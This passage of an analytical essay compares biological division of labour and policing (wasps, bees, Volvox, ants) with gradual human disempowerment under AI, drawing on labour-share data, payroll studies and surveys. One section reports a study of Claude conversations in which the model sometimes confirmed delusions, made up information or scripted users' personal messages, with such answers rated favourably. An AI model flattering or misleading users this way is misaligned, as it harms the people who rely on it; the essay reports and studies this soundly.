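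A suppressed bee still gains from the brood she raises, but the savers got nothing for staying at home. They still had reason to protest, so officials would have had to restrain them indefinitely. People in this position often hide their views, which leaves rulers unsure how much discontent there is and makes open resistance more sudden when it comes.

On the other hand, a state can deter resistance with less complete policing than wasps seem to need. A wasp whose egg is destroyed loses only the egg, but a protester can lose her job or her freedom, so even a modest chance of being identified may keep her at home.

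Laws that bind officials as well as citizens are closer to policing in biology. In India, police sent vans with 360-degree cameras to demonstrations and compared the faces in the crowd with their databases. According to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), petitioners in two court cases are asking judges to declare this surveillance unconstitutional and have the data destroyed. If the judges agree, the law will restrain the police as well as the protesters.

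Ordinary policing is a little mutual in this way, because officers live under the laws they enforce and may have friends in the crowd. Robots would not be subject to those laws or have friends among the protesters, so automating the police would make human societies less like beehives while making suppression more effective.

### Whether people would resist in time

All this assumes that people will let states and firms develop the means to suppress them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but mostly leave out how each loss might provoke people into stopping the next. History suggests that people are unlikely to be so passive. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s.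 American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that they may not all follow the same path.

The objection exposes a gap in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They discuss protest and revolution mainly to explain how AI could prevent them, which answers the objection only if the means of suppression are available before serious resistance begins. The Luddites are an awkward precedent for both sides because they did resist and the British government did defeat them, but it needed about 12,000 soldiers. Jedlička concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps for decades.

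The American public cares about how AI is developed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government.

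This opinion may be hard to turn into policy. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of poll respondents chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become an issue in major election races, which gives voters something specific to oppose. It also reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Competition between states was therefore already working against what most voters wanted, as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts, although voters could still change the government.

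AI company employees have more direct power, because their employers need them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were not passive, but they made a request and did not threaten to stop work. A strike by AI researchers would be a powerful threat while companies depend on them, but a much weaker one once AI can do the research.

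The poll and the letter support Jedlička's claim that people will object, but they are weaker evidence on whether people will succeed. People have the best chance early, while governments and companies still need them, but the harm is also hardest to see then. Resistance could alter the outcome without a revolt, for example if voters obtained strict limits on police surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to weaken such limits, but they have not shown that it must.

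### How far the mechanism is present

AI surveillance can discourage people from resisting, much as policing discourages worker bees from laying eggs. Judging by the Chinese data, it appears to have done so to a moderate degree. The parallel with conflict suppression in biology is only partial, because people under surveillance do not police their rulers in return or share in what their obedience produces. Suppression by AI is therefore less stable than the biological kind and less likely to benefit the group as a whole.

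Replacing the people who can refuse orders would be a greater change, and it has barely begun. No government has yet put down a large uprising without soldiers or police, so the number of people needed to put one down is a better measure of this danger than the number of cameras.

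## How division of labour makes parts dependent

The officials, bankers and power workers who defeated Kapp had leverage because Berlin could not function without them. But none of them could have lived for long on only what they produced themselves. Division of labour had made the workers and the city depend on each other, and it has the same effect in bodies and insect colonies.

Division of labour limits autonomy differently from policing. Policed honeybee workers still have ovaries, and many start laying eggs when the queen dies, but a fully specialised cell could not survive and reproduce alone even if nothing stopped it from leaving.

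### When specialisation pays

An organism must survive and reproduce, and resources it uses for one are unavailable for the other. Michod (2006), in *The group covariance effect and fitness trade-offs during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, asked when a group of cells does better by splitting the two tasks among its members. Michod calculated a group's fitness by multiplying its cells' average survival by their average reproduction. Averages are appropriate because the cells share the results of their work, as when half of them swim and the whole group moves.

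Suppose each cell scores between 0 and 1 on each of two tasks. A complete specialist scores 1 on one task and 0 on the other, so a pair with one specialist of each kind averages 0.5 on both and has a fitness of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The specialist pair is fitter than a pair of generalists if a generalist scores below 0.5 on each task. For example, generalists that score 0.3 on each task have a fitness of 0.09, just over a third of the specialists' fitness, while generalists that score 0.7 have a fitness of 0.49, nearly twice the specialists'.

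Each specialist has a fitness of zero alone, because one survives but leaves no offspring and the other dies before it can reproduce. A generalist that manages 0.3 on each task can survive and reproduce alone, though poorly. Specialisation therefore nearly triples the pair's fitness while making each cell dependent on the other, without any policing.

Michod expressed the benefit of combining different cells as a general formula:

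group fitness = average fitness of the cells − Cov(survival, reproduction)

Two identical generalists have a covariance of zero, so the pair's fitness is the same as each cell's fitness alone. The two specialists have an average cell fitness of zero and a covariance of −0.25, so all of the pair's fitness comes from combining them.

In a simulation, Michod put 10,000 cells into groups of six. The cells began with every degree of specialisation, under a trade-off that made generalists inefficient. After 100 generations they had specialised completely. A solitary cell could achieve a fitness of at most 0.092, roughly half that of the specialised groups. The average fitness that the cells in those groups would have had living alone had fallen almost to zero, although they multiplied well inside their groups. When Michod changed the trade-off so that generalists were efficient, the cells did not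 specialise.

Generalists can be inefficient for several reasons. In *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021) mention tasks that take a lot of resources to start, which favour a cell that starts once and then does a lot of the same work. Other tasks interfere with each other. For example, the oxygen that cyanobacteria release in photosynthesis destroys the enzymes they use to capture nitrogen.

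The kind of trade-off that Michod's model requires can evolve quickly. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* (2021) describes an experiment that exposed ten lines of the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* to rotifers, tiny animals that eat it. Within 500 generations the algae had evolved to grow in groups, and their trade-off between survival and reproduction had come to penalise generalists, which is a condition for division of labour but does not amount to it.

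### Volvox and its relatives

*Chlamydomonas* belongs to a group of freshwater algae that is unusually good for studying specialisation, because its living members range from single cells to colonies of thousands. Multicellularity evolved in this group about 240 million years ago. Most of the figures below come from *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity* (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023), and those for *Pleodorina* come from *Volvox* (Oxford University Press).

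| Alga | Cells in a colony | Cells that normally never reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| *Chlamydomonas* | 1 | None |
| *Gonium* | 8 to 16 | None |
| *Eudorina* and similar algae | 16 to 64 | None |
| *Astrephomene* | 32 or 64 | 2 to 4 |
| *Pleodorina californica* | 64 or 128 | 24 or 48 |
| *Volvox carteri* | About 2,000 | All but about 16 |

Each colony in the table grows from a single cell, so its members are clones. High relatedness alone therefore cannot explain why only some of these algae have sterile cells. Size seems to be the missing factor, because the algae are denser than water and have to swim to stay near the light.

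They swim by beating whip-like flagella. A cell uses the same structures to anchor its flagella and to organise its own division, and the rigid cell wall prevents it from doing both at once. The flagella can keep beating for up to five rounds of division, enough to make a colony of 32 cells. A larger colony risks losing its ability to swim while its cells divide.

Weight is a further problem. A cell that will produce a colony of 100 cells usually grows to about 100 times its original volume and then divides repeatedly. If every cell does this, doubling the number of cells doubles the weight that each one must hold up with its own flagella. Solari, Kessler and Michod (2006) modelled this in *A Hydrodynamics Approach to the Evolution of Multicellularity*. With their measurements of *Chlamydomonas*, the model predicts that a colony in which every cell reproduces would start to sink at about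 30 cells. Above that limit, the model requires a growing proportion of sterile cells that stay small and only swim. The limit is approximate, since some real colonies of 64 cells manage without sterile cells. Large colonies also swim faster if the reproductive cells lose their flagella and move inside, where they no longer add to the drag.

In *Volvox carteri*, the division of labour is complete. Its small outer cells have two flagella each, swim for a few days and die. Its 16 or so large inner cells, called gonidia, each divide to form a new colony. An embryo's cells divide evenly until there are 32. The two types begin to differ when half of these cells divide unevenly, each producing a large cell and a small one. The large cells soon stop dividing while the small ones continue.

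Marilyn and David Kirk spent decades finding out what makes a cell become reproductive or become a swimmer. They hoped to discover a special substance that marked out the reproductive cells, but their experiments kept supporting a rival idea they had tried to disprove, that only size mattered (Kirk and Kirk, 2004, *Exploring germ-soma differentiation in Volvox*). Cells wider than about 8 thousandths of a millimetre when division ends become reproductive, and smaller ones become swimmers. When the Kirks used heat to stop embryos dividing at 128 cells, while most cells were still near that size, some grew into adults with as many as 124 reproductive cells and hardly any swimmers. Embryos that completed one more round of division had the normal number of reproductive cells. Andy Ransick, a visiting scientist, used microsurgery to create large cells in a region that normally produces only swimmers,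 and those that survived also became reproductive.

### What happens when regA is lost

In *Volvox carteri*, small cells switch on a gene called *regA*, which prevents them from growing and reproducing. Biologists still disagree about how it does this. The small cells keep most of the genes for building photosynthetic machinery fairly active, which is evidence against the long-standing idea that *regA* works by shutting those genes down.

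Swimmers keep everything they need to reproduce, but the *regA* gene stops them from doing so. In mutants without a working copy, the small cells develop flagella and swim as usual. Then, instead of dying, they enlarge, turn into gonidia and produce new colonies with the same mutation. They can also make eggs or sperm under conditions that trigger sexual reproduction. Robert Huskey and a colleague traced all 39 such strains they analysed to this gene.

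*Cancer across the tree of life* (2015) classes this change as a cancer-like form of cheating. The comparison is loose, because every cell in these colonies carries the mutation, so the mutants have no normal neighbours to exploit. But the colony loses its permanent swimmers, which a large colony needs to stay afloat, according to Solari and colleagues' model. The mutant cells also self-destruct under heat that leaves normal swimmers unharmed.

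The gene probably began as a way to survive hard times. *Chlamydomonas* has a related gene, *RLS1*, which it switches on when it runs short of light, phosphorus or sulphur. The gene stops the cell from reproducing until conditions improve. Grochau-Wright and colleagues describe a mutant without *RLS1* that kept multiplying when phosphate ran short. It outnumbered normal cells at first, but later survived less well. In an ancestor of *Volvox*, a duplicate of this gene seems to have come under the control of cell size. The pause in reproduction, which had helped individual cells survive shortages, became permanent and now benefits the colony.

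*regA* does not explain every case. The gene also exists in relatives of *Volvox* that have no sterile cells, and *Astrephomene* has a few sterile cells but apparently no *regA*. Specialised cells seem to have evolved between four and six times among these algae, so there must be other ways to produce them.

### How a larva becomes a queen or a worker

Insect castes also start from the same genes. For about her first three days, a female honeybee larva can become either a queen or a worker. Workers feed future queens royal jelly, which acts by changing the larva's hormone levels. Both castes have lost abilities that a solitary bee needs. A worker usually has fewer than a dozen egg-producing tubes in each ovary, whereas a queen has well over a hundred. A queen lacks the pollen baskets and wax glands that workers use to gather food and build comb, so she cannot start a colony alone.

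In ants, adults seem to have gained control over larvae gradually. Some ant larvae feed themselves on prey that adults bring to the nest, while others must wait for an adult to feed them. Matte and LeBoeuf (2025) compared ant species and found that passive larvae evolved when adults began feeding them individually, usually on processed food. Species with more passive larvae also had larger colonies, a greater size difference between queens and workers, and workers that were less able to reproduce. The data best fit a sequence in which adult care increased first and allowed queens and workers to diverge. Comparing living species can't prove this sequence, but it makes sense because whoever controls a larva's food can influence what kind of adult it becomes.

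An insect with physical castes is often committed to its role by adulthood. The first social insects had no such castes, and *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality* (Field, 2025) explains why specialising was then harder for selection to favour. A female whose body suited her for both laying eggs and foraging might gain little in one task by giving up the other. Her partner might produce more than she could use or less than she needed, and with nothing to coordinate them, both females might take the same role. Specialising could bring larger benefits later, once bodies had begun to adapt to particular tasks.

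### Why specialisation becomes extreme

In the example of two cells, each has much more to gain from specialising once its partner has done so. If one of the poor generalists becomes a pure survivor and the other stays as it was, the pair's fitness rises only from 0.09 to 0.0975. If the other then becomes a pure reproducer, the pair's fitness rises to 0.25.

In *Division of labour and the evolution of extreme specialization*, Cooper and West (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a broader model of groups in which some members help others. Division of labour usually evolved when specialists were much more efficient and conflict within the group was low. When it did, selection favoured extreme forms, in which some members depended completely on the help of others. Cooper and West argue that this can produce mutual dependence and so drive transitions such as those to bodies and insect colonies.

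In the model from the University of Oxford's *The evolution of division of labour*, the more evenly a group shares the benefits of helping, the less a helper gains from its own work and the more likely selection is to favour specialists. This makes sense because extra survival is worth little to a helper that barely reproduces, but a lot to a neighbour that reproduces for both. As an exception to the rule about conflict, division of labour may evolve even among individuals with strongly opposed interests if they cannot survive or reproduce without cooperation. *Fitness drivers of division of labor in vertebrates* (2026) similarly finds that harsh environments favour it among vertebrates, whose helpers can often still breed.

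Specialisation can also be advantageous when specialists are no more efficient at their tasks. Members may already be suited to different jobs, like the partners in egalitarian transitions. Cooper and colleagues found that a cell's position in the group can create such a difference even among clones. In a branching group, for instance, a cell with two neighbours receives less help than a cell with three, so it loses less by giving up reproduction to become a helper.

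Clones in identical positions can also benefit from division of labour if those that reproduce make especially good use of help. Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, give an example with cells in a chain. Each generalist can produce one offspring unaided and gets half an offspring's worth of help from each of its two neighbours, so it produces two. A specialised reproducer can produce two unaided and, if it sits between two helpers, gets 1.5 more from each, so it produces five, while the helpers produce none. In a long chain where helpers and reproducers alternate, each pair produces five offspring, compared with four for two generalists. The advantage depends on how well the reproducer uses help, because if it gained only 1 from each neighbour, twice what a generalist gains, the two arrangements would be equal.

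But the cells have to coordinate their roles. If each cell in the chain took a role at random, a reproducer would have one helper beside it on average and would produce 3.5 offspring. Each pair of cells would also average 3.5, fewer than two generalists would produce. Cooper and colleagues point out that coordination would have to evolve before division of labour or alongside it, which may have made this route rare. *Volvox* coordinates its cells by dividing some of them unevenly. Biologists do not yet know which real organisms, if any, began to specialise without efficiency gains for the specialists themselves.

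Forming a group does not make specialisation inevitable. Simpson (2012), in *The evolutionary history of division of labour*, notes that many colonial animals still have no division of labour, some after as long as 500 million years.

### Simpler parts

A part that does fewer jobs needs less equipment. A human red blood cell expels its nucleus and loses its mitochondria as it matures, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen. It can no longer divide and has little ability to repair itself, and it wears out after about four months. A single-celled organism could not live like this, because it has to find food, avoid predators and reproduce without help.

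McShea (2002), in *A Complexity Drain on Cells in the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested whether such losses were part of a general pattern by counting the types of internal part in free-living cells with nuclei and in the cells of animals and land plants. The animal and plant cells had significantly fewer types. McShea's explanation is that once the body takes over feeding, defence and reproduction, a cell gains nothing by maintaining its own structures for those purposes, and selection favours losing them because that saves resources.

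The comparison shows a difference between living groups, but it does not trace the losses in any one lineage. Today's free-living cells have been evolving for as long as animals have, so part of the gap could come from structures that the free-living cells gained. Simpler cells also don't mean a simpler organism, since an animal has many kinds of cell, even if each kind is simpler than an amoeba. *Three Trends in the History of Life* (McShea, 2015) links the loss of complexity inside the parts to increases in the number of levels of organisation and in the variety of parts just below the whole.

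Anderson and McShea (2001), in *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, looked for the same pattern in insects and argued that workers in large, complex colonies tend to be simpler than workers in small ones, with a narrower range of abilities. Matte and LeBoeuf's finding that workers in more complex ant societies have less reproductive potential supports part of this. But Anderson and McShea's paper is a review of examples, and there is no obvious way to measure a worker's complexity with a single number. Even a very specialised ant keeps her legs, gut and brain, so she has lost far less than a red blood cell.

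Workers in larger colonies can also take fewer resources to make. Discover Magazine's *Ants Make Individuals Weaker to Build Bigger Societies* reports that they tend to have thinner armour. A thin-shelled ant is easier to kill, but a large colony can survive the loss and defend itself through numbers and coordination. This is stronger evidence that the workers take fewer resources to make than that they are less complex, because they still have armour.

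### What the whole loses without its specialists

If either cell in a pair of specialists dies, the pair's fitness falls from 0.25 to zero, because the surviving cell can't do the other's task. If one of the poor generalists dies, the other still has a fitness of 0.09. Specialisation makes the whole more productive, but it removes the spare abilities that let one part fill in for another.

In some *Volvox* mutants, embryos never divide unevenly, so no cell is large enough to become a gonidium and all of them become swimmers. Such a colony would swim well but leave no descendants. Kirk and Kirk explain that biologists can keep these mutants alive only by also removing *regA*, which allows the swimmers to turn into reproductive cells. In a normal colony, the swimmers cannot replace the gonidia in this way.

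The whole may need a kind of part without needing any particular one. A *Volvox* colony can lose a few of its 2,000 swimming cells, and a large ant colony loses foragers every day. A honeybee colony has only one queen, but it can replace her if it still has a young enough larva to raise. The harm from losing a specialist therefore depends on how many others can do the same work and how quickly the whole can make more. Even when each specialist is expendable, the whole has to keep using resources to make replacements. A human body makes about two million red blood cells every second to replace those that wear out.

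## Whether handing work to AI is division of labour or replacement

Handing work to AI could turn people into specialists the economy cannot do without, like cells in a body, or it could make them surplus. A body has to keep making red blood cells because no other kind of cell can carry enough oxygen. Employers have needed people in a similar way. Any one clerk or programmer may be easy to replace, but until recently the replacement had to be another person. If AI can do the work instead, employers may no longer need people.

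### What an employer loses when people withdraw

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as with pilots and aeroplanes, and substitutes if one can take the other's place, as with taxi drivers and driverless taxis.

Suppose an insurance company settles 100 claims a day, and people do a tenth of the work. In one arrangement, AI does most of the work on every claim, but each claim also needs a short step that only a person can do. The company then needs people and AI in fixed proportions, and if the people walk out, it settles no claims. In another arrangement, AI settles 90 claims alone and people settle the other 10, which AI could have settled just as well. If these people walk out, the company loses a tenth of its output until it buys more AI.

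People do the same amount of work in both arrangements but have very different bargaining power. In the first, they could demand almost anything the company can afford, while in the second they cannot ask for more than the price of having AI handle ten claims. The share of tasks that AI performs is therefore a poor guide to how much influence people keep.

Even in the first arrangement, people have power only as a group. If thousands of them can do the short step, the company can dismiss anyone who asks for a rise, but not all of them. Similarly, a *Volvox* colony can spare a few of its swimming cells but not all of them.

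Most work falls between these extremes. A standard formula for an intermediate case is

output = (½√*P* + ½√*A*)²

where *P* is the amount of human work and *A* the amount of AI work. Either can produce something alone, but they produce more together. Suppose human work stays at 1 while AI grows, and competition sets people's pay at what a little more of their work would add to output.

| Amount of AI | Total output | People's pay | People's share of income | Output lost if people withdraw |
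|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 24% | 42% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 2.8 | 9% | 17% |

When AI grows a hundredfold, people's pay rises more than fivefold, but they lose most of their power to disrupt the economy by stopping work. So relative disempowerment could coexist with rising wages. But the rise in pay is not guaranteed, because if people and AI were fully interchangeable, nobody would pay a person more than the price of having AI do the same job.

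### Whether people will stay useful

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI mainly to substitute for human labour. They use a cup of coffee to show how the present economy relies on human workers and consumers. A customer can buy the coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, whether or not they care about her, and because she has earned money by being useful to somebody else. If AI did most of the work, people's wages would no longer pay for most of the coffee, and without large-scale redistribution businesses would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

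They expect competition to push firms towards AI, and they doubt that people will find new work as workers did after earlier machines were introduced. Someone using a calculator still had to know which sum to do, but AI can increasingly work that out as well as do the arithmetic.

Many economists are less worried, because automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) gives the example of American bank tellers. The number of cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet there were slightly more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling services.

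Whether AI replaces workers depends on demand. If AI does nine tenths of the work on every insurance claim, each employee can settle ten times as many. The insurer then needs all its staff only if it has ten times as many claims. If it has three times as many, it needs three tenths of its staff.

Technology also creates new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) argued that this is the main reason automation has not steadily reduced the demand for labour. They also found, however, that new tasks had appeared more slowly in recent decades. Autor and colleagues later estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940.

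The disagreement is about who will do the next set of new tasks. A cash machine could not learn to advise a customer about a mortgage, so that work went to people. An AI model may learn a new task before many people have trained for it. Customers may still prefer a human teacher or footballer, and such work could employ a lot of people. But customers would need an income to pay for it, and a strike by footballers would not give anyone much influence over the rest of the economy.

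### Labour's falling share

On the most widely quoted measure, labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), well below the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). A different measure, which compares pay and benefits with all domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and the year could be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

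Kulveit and colleagues used a different data series, so these figures do not directly contradict theirs. But on the Bureau's measure, labour's share had fallen a long way before chatbots existed, which weakens the argument that the share will hold up under AI because it held up after the introduction of tractors and computers.

For the same reason, AI cannot be responsible for most of the decline. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the share was already mostly between 54 and 57 per cent from 2010 onwards. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune that recent productivity gains also predated AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*. Some of the income that labour lost has gone to profits. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that corporate profits rose 9 per cent in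 the second quarter of 2026.

Labour's falling share of income is still informative about whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them. If AI were becoming plentiful but still needed people, who were scarce, people should be able to claim more of what the two produced together, and labour's share would rise. It has instead kept falling as AI has spread, which is at least not what we would expect if AI had already made people more indispensable. Other causes could easily be hiding such an effect, though, because AI is still new to most workplaces. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 55 per cent of workers did not use AI regularly. Nine per cent said that it saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

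### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show more directly where employers may be using AI in place of people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It compares occupations that are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks, with less exposed ones. Software development and customer service are both highly exposed. By September 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the less exposed ones, even after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers was stable.

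The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026 and puts the gap at 19 per cent. The gap measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. For example, if their employment had grown by 10 per cent in less exposed occupations, a 19 per cent gap would mean that it had shrunk by 11 per cent in exposed ones. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. People who never get a first job cannot become experienced workers, so the gap could eventually spread to older workers.

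The researchers also separated occupations by how people use AI in them. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where AI did tasks in place of people. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helped people with their tasks, especially for experienced workers. Replacement and specialisation therefore seem to be happening at the same time. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

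Other research shows a similar split. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of freelancers in which demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes work by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total wages grew on average in sectors more exposed to AI but declined where AI could directly take over the work.

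Whether AI caused the gap among young workers is less certain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends started before generative AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the last objection too. If exposed jobs were already declining, something else must explain at least part of the fall. Rising interest rates are one rival explanation, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues find that the gap remains after they account for them.

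Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a national household survey and did not find it. They expected it to be easiest to see in summer, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. But the rate did not jump in the summer of 2026 or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the conclusion.

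These results can be compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop and so leave the exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, supports this explanation. Among new graduates whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Their losses could be too small to see in an average for all graduates.

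Workers' own accounts are more encouraging. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6 per cent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. The new kinds of job give some support to economists who expect AI to create new tasks. But the payroll data show a fall in hiring, and workers cannot report losing jobs that were never advertised.

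### Scientists and the work that remains

Scientists use AI more than most other workers, so their experience may show what happens in other jobs as it spreads. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

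AI sped up analysis, coding and writing more than physical experiments. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Scientists also spent much time checking AI's output, so the bottleneck had moved from having ideas to testing them. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI has not yet mastered still hold back discovery.

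This is close to the insurance company whose claims all need a short human step. Suppose AI raises the number of hypotheses a laboratory proposes each month from 10 to 100, but the laboratory can still test only 10. A technician who can test one more becomes more valuable, because the laboratory can choose the most promising of 100 candidates. If the technicians leave, the hypotheses are of little use. Here AI and people are complements, much like the two specialists in Michod's model.

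The figures call for caution because the survey relies on scientists' own estimates of the time they saved, and most of the researchers worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. The survey also describes experienced professionals who already had jobs, whereas the clearest losses in the payroll data are among people trying to get a job.

The bigger uncertainty is how long people will be needed at the bottleneck. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects human experts to help reduce the backlog "in the short-term", by using their judgement and practical knowledge of laboratories to decide which proposals to test. But it also describes efforts to use AI to remove such bottlenecks, and research areas where an AI system can order an experiment as if it were calling a piece of software. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, computers can already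 check many results. People whose work complements AI can therefore be replaced once AI learns the remaining step, even if their own abilities stay the same.

### Who makes the decisions

People can keep doing work while losing the power to decide what work to do, or the reverse. The owner of a business that AI runs may do no work but can still close it. A courier whose app sets every stop and turn makes few decisions but does work that the company needs. The courier is more like a liver cell, which the body needs but which divides only when other cells signal it to. Handing over decisions can therefore subordinate people whose work is still needed.

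Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. By this definition, asking for advice is not disempowering in itself, since a patient who follows a good doctor's instructions may be acting entirely in line with what she wants.

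A conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. In a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact rates are less reliable than the broad pattern.

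Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI model confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of people handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions were rarer, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

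In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged, and some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.018 per cent of conversations, researchers found signs that users had acted against their values. This is probably an underestimate, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice.

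Users also seemed to like being disempowered, at least at first. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than usual. This is a problem for companies that train models to produce answers people like. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether people's behaviour had changed or just the kind of user who leaves ratings.

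Two of the four researchers also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study proposes a link between the two ideas. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win, and their human members mostly defer to AI, work that matters to the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge. The conversations do not test this, because they show delegation mainly in private life. Delegation was least common in technical work, where human–AI teams have advanced furthest.

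Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. They may have read the other answers carefully without following up, so the lack of a follow-up is not evidence of blind trust. Scientists usually supplied their own ideas when working on a specific research question, but often asked AI what to investigate when exploring possible directions. AI may therefore have more influence over the research agenda than over individual studies.

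Careful checking is hard to maintain when AI makes decisions quickly. If an AI system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a person needs three minutes to check each one, she can check only 20 an hour. A company would need 50 people to check them all, and a competitor that checked one decision in 50 would save 49 salaries. Unless mistakes are expensive, companies are likely to let checking become a formality.

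Formal approval gives people little bargaining power. An employee who approves everything unread can in theory halt the whole process, as the workers in the first insurance example could. But her employer would lose nothing by removing her, unless a law required a human signature. Without such a law, she complements the AI only if she catches mistakes it would miss.

### When a part is no longer needed

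Experienced scientists who test and check AI's proposals currently look like specialists whose work has become more valuable. Young people whom firms no longer hire for jobs exposed to AI look more like workers who have been replaced, even if AI turns out to explain only part of the gap. The scientists' position is also less secure than a muscle cell's, because a muscle cell doesn't compete with another kind of part that improves every few months. AI companies are trying to automate exactly the tasks that still need people.

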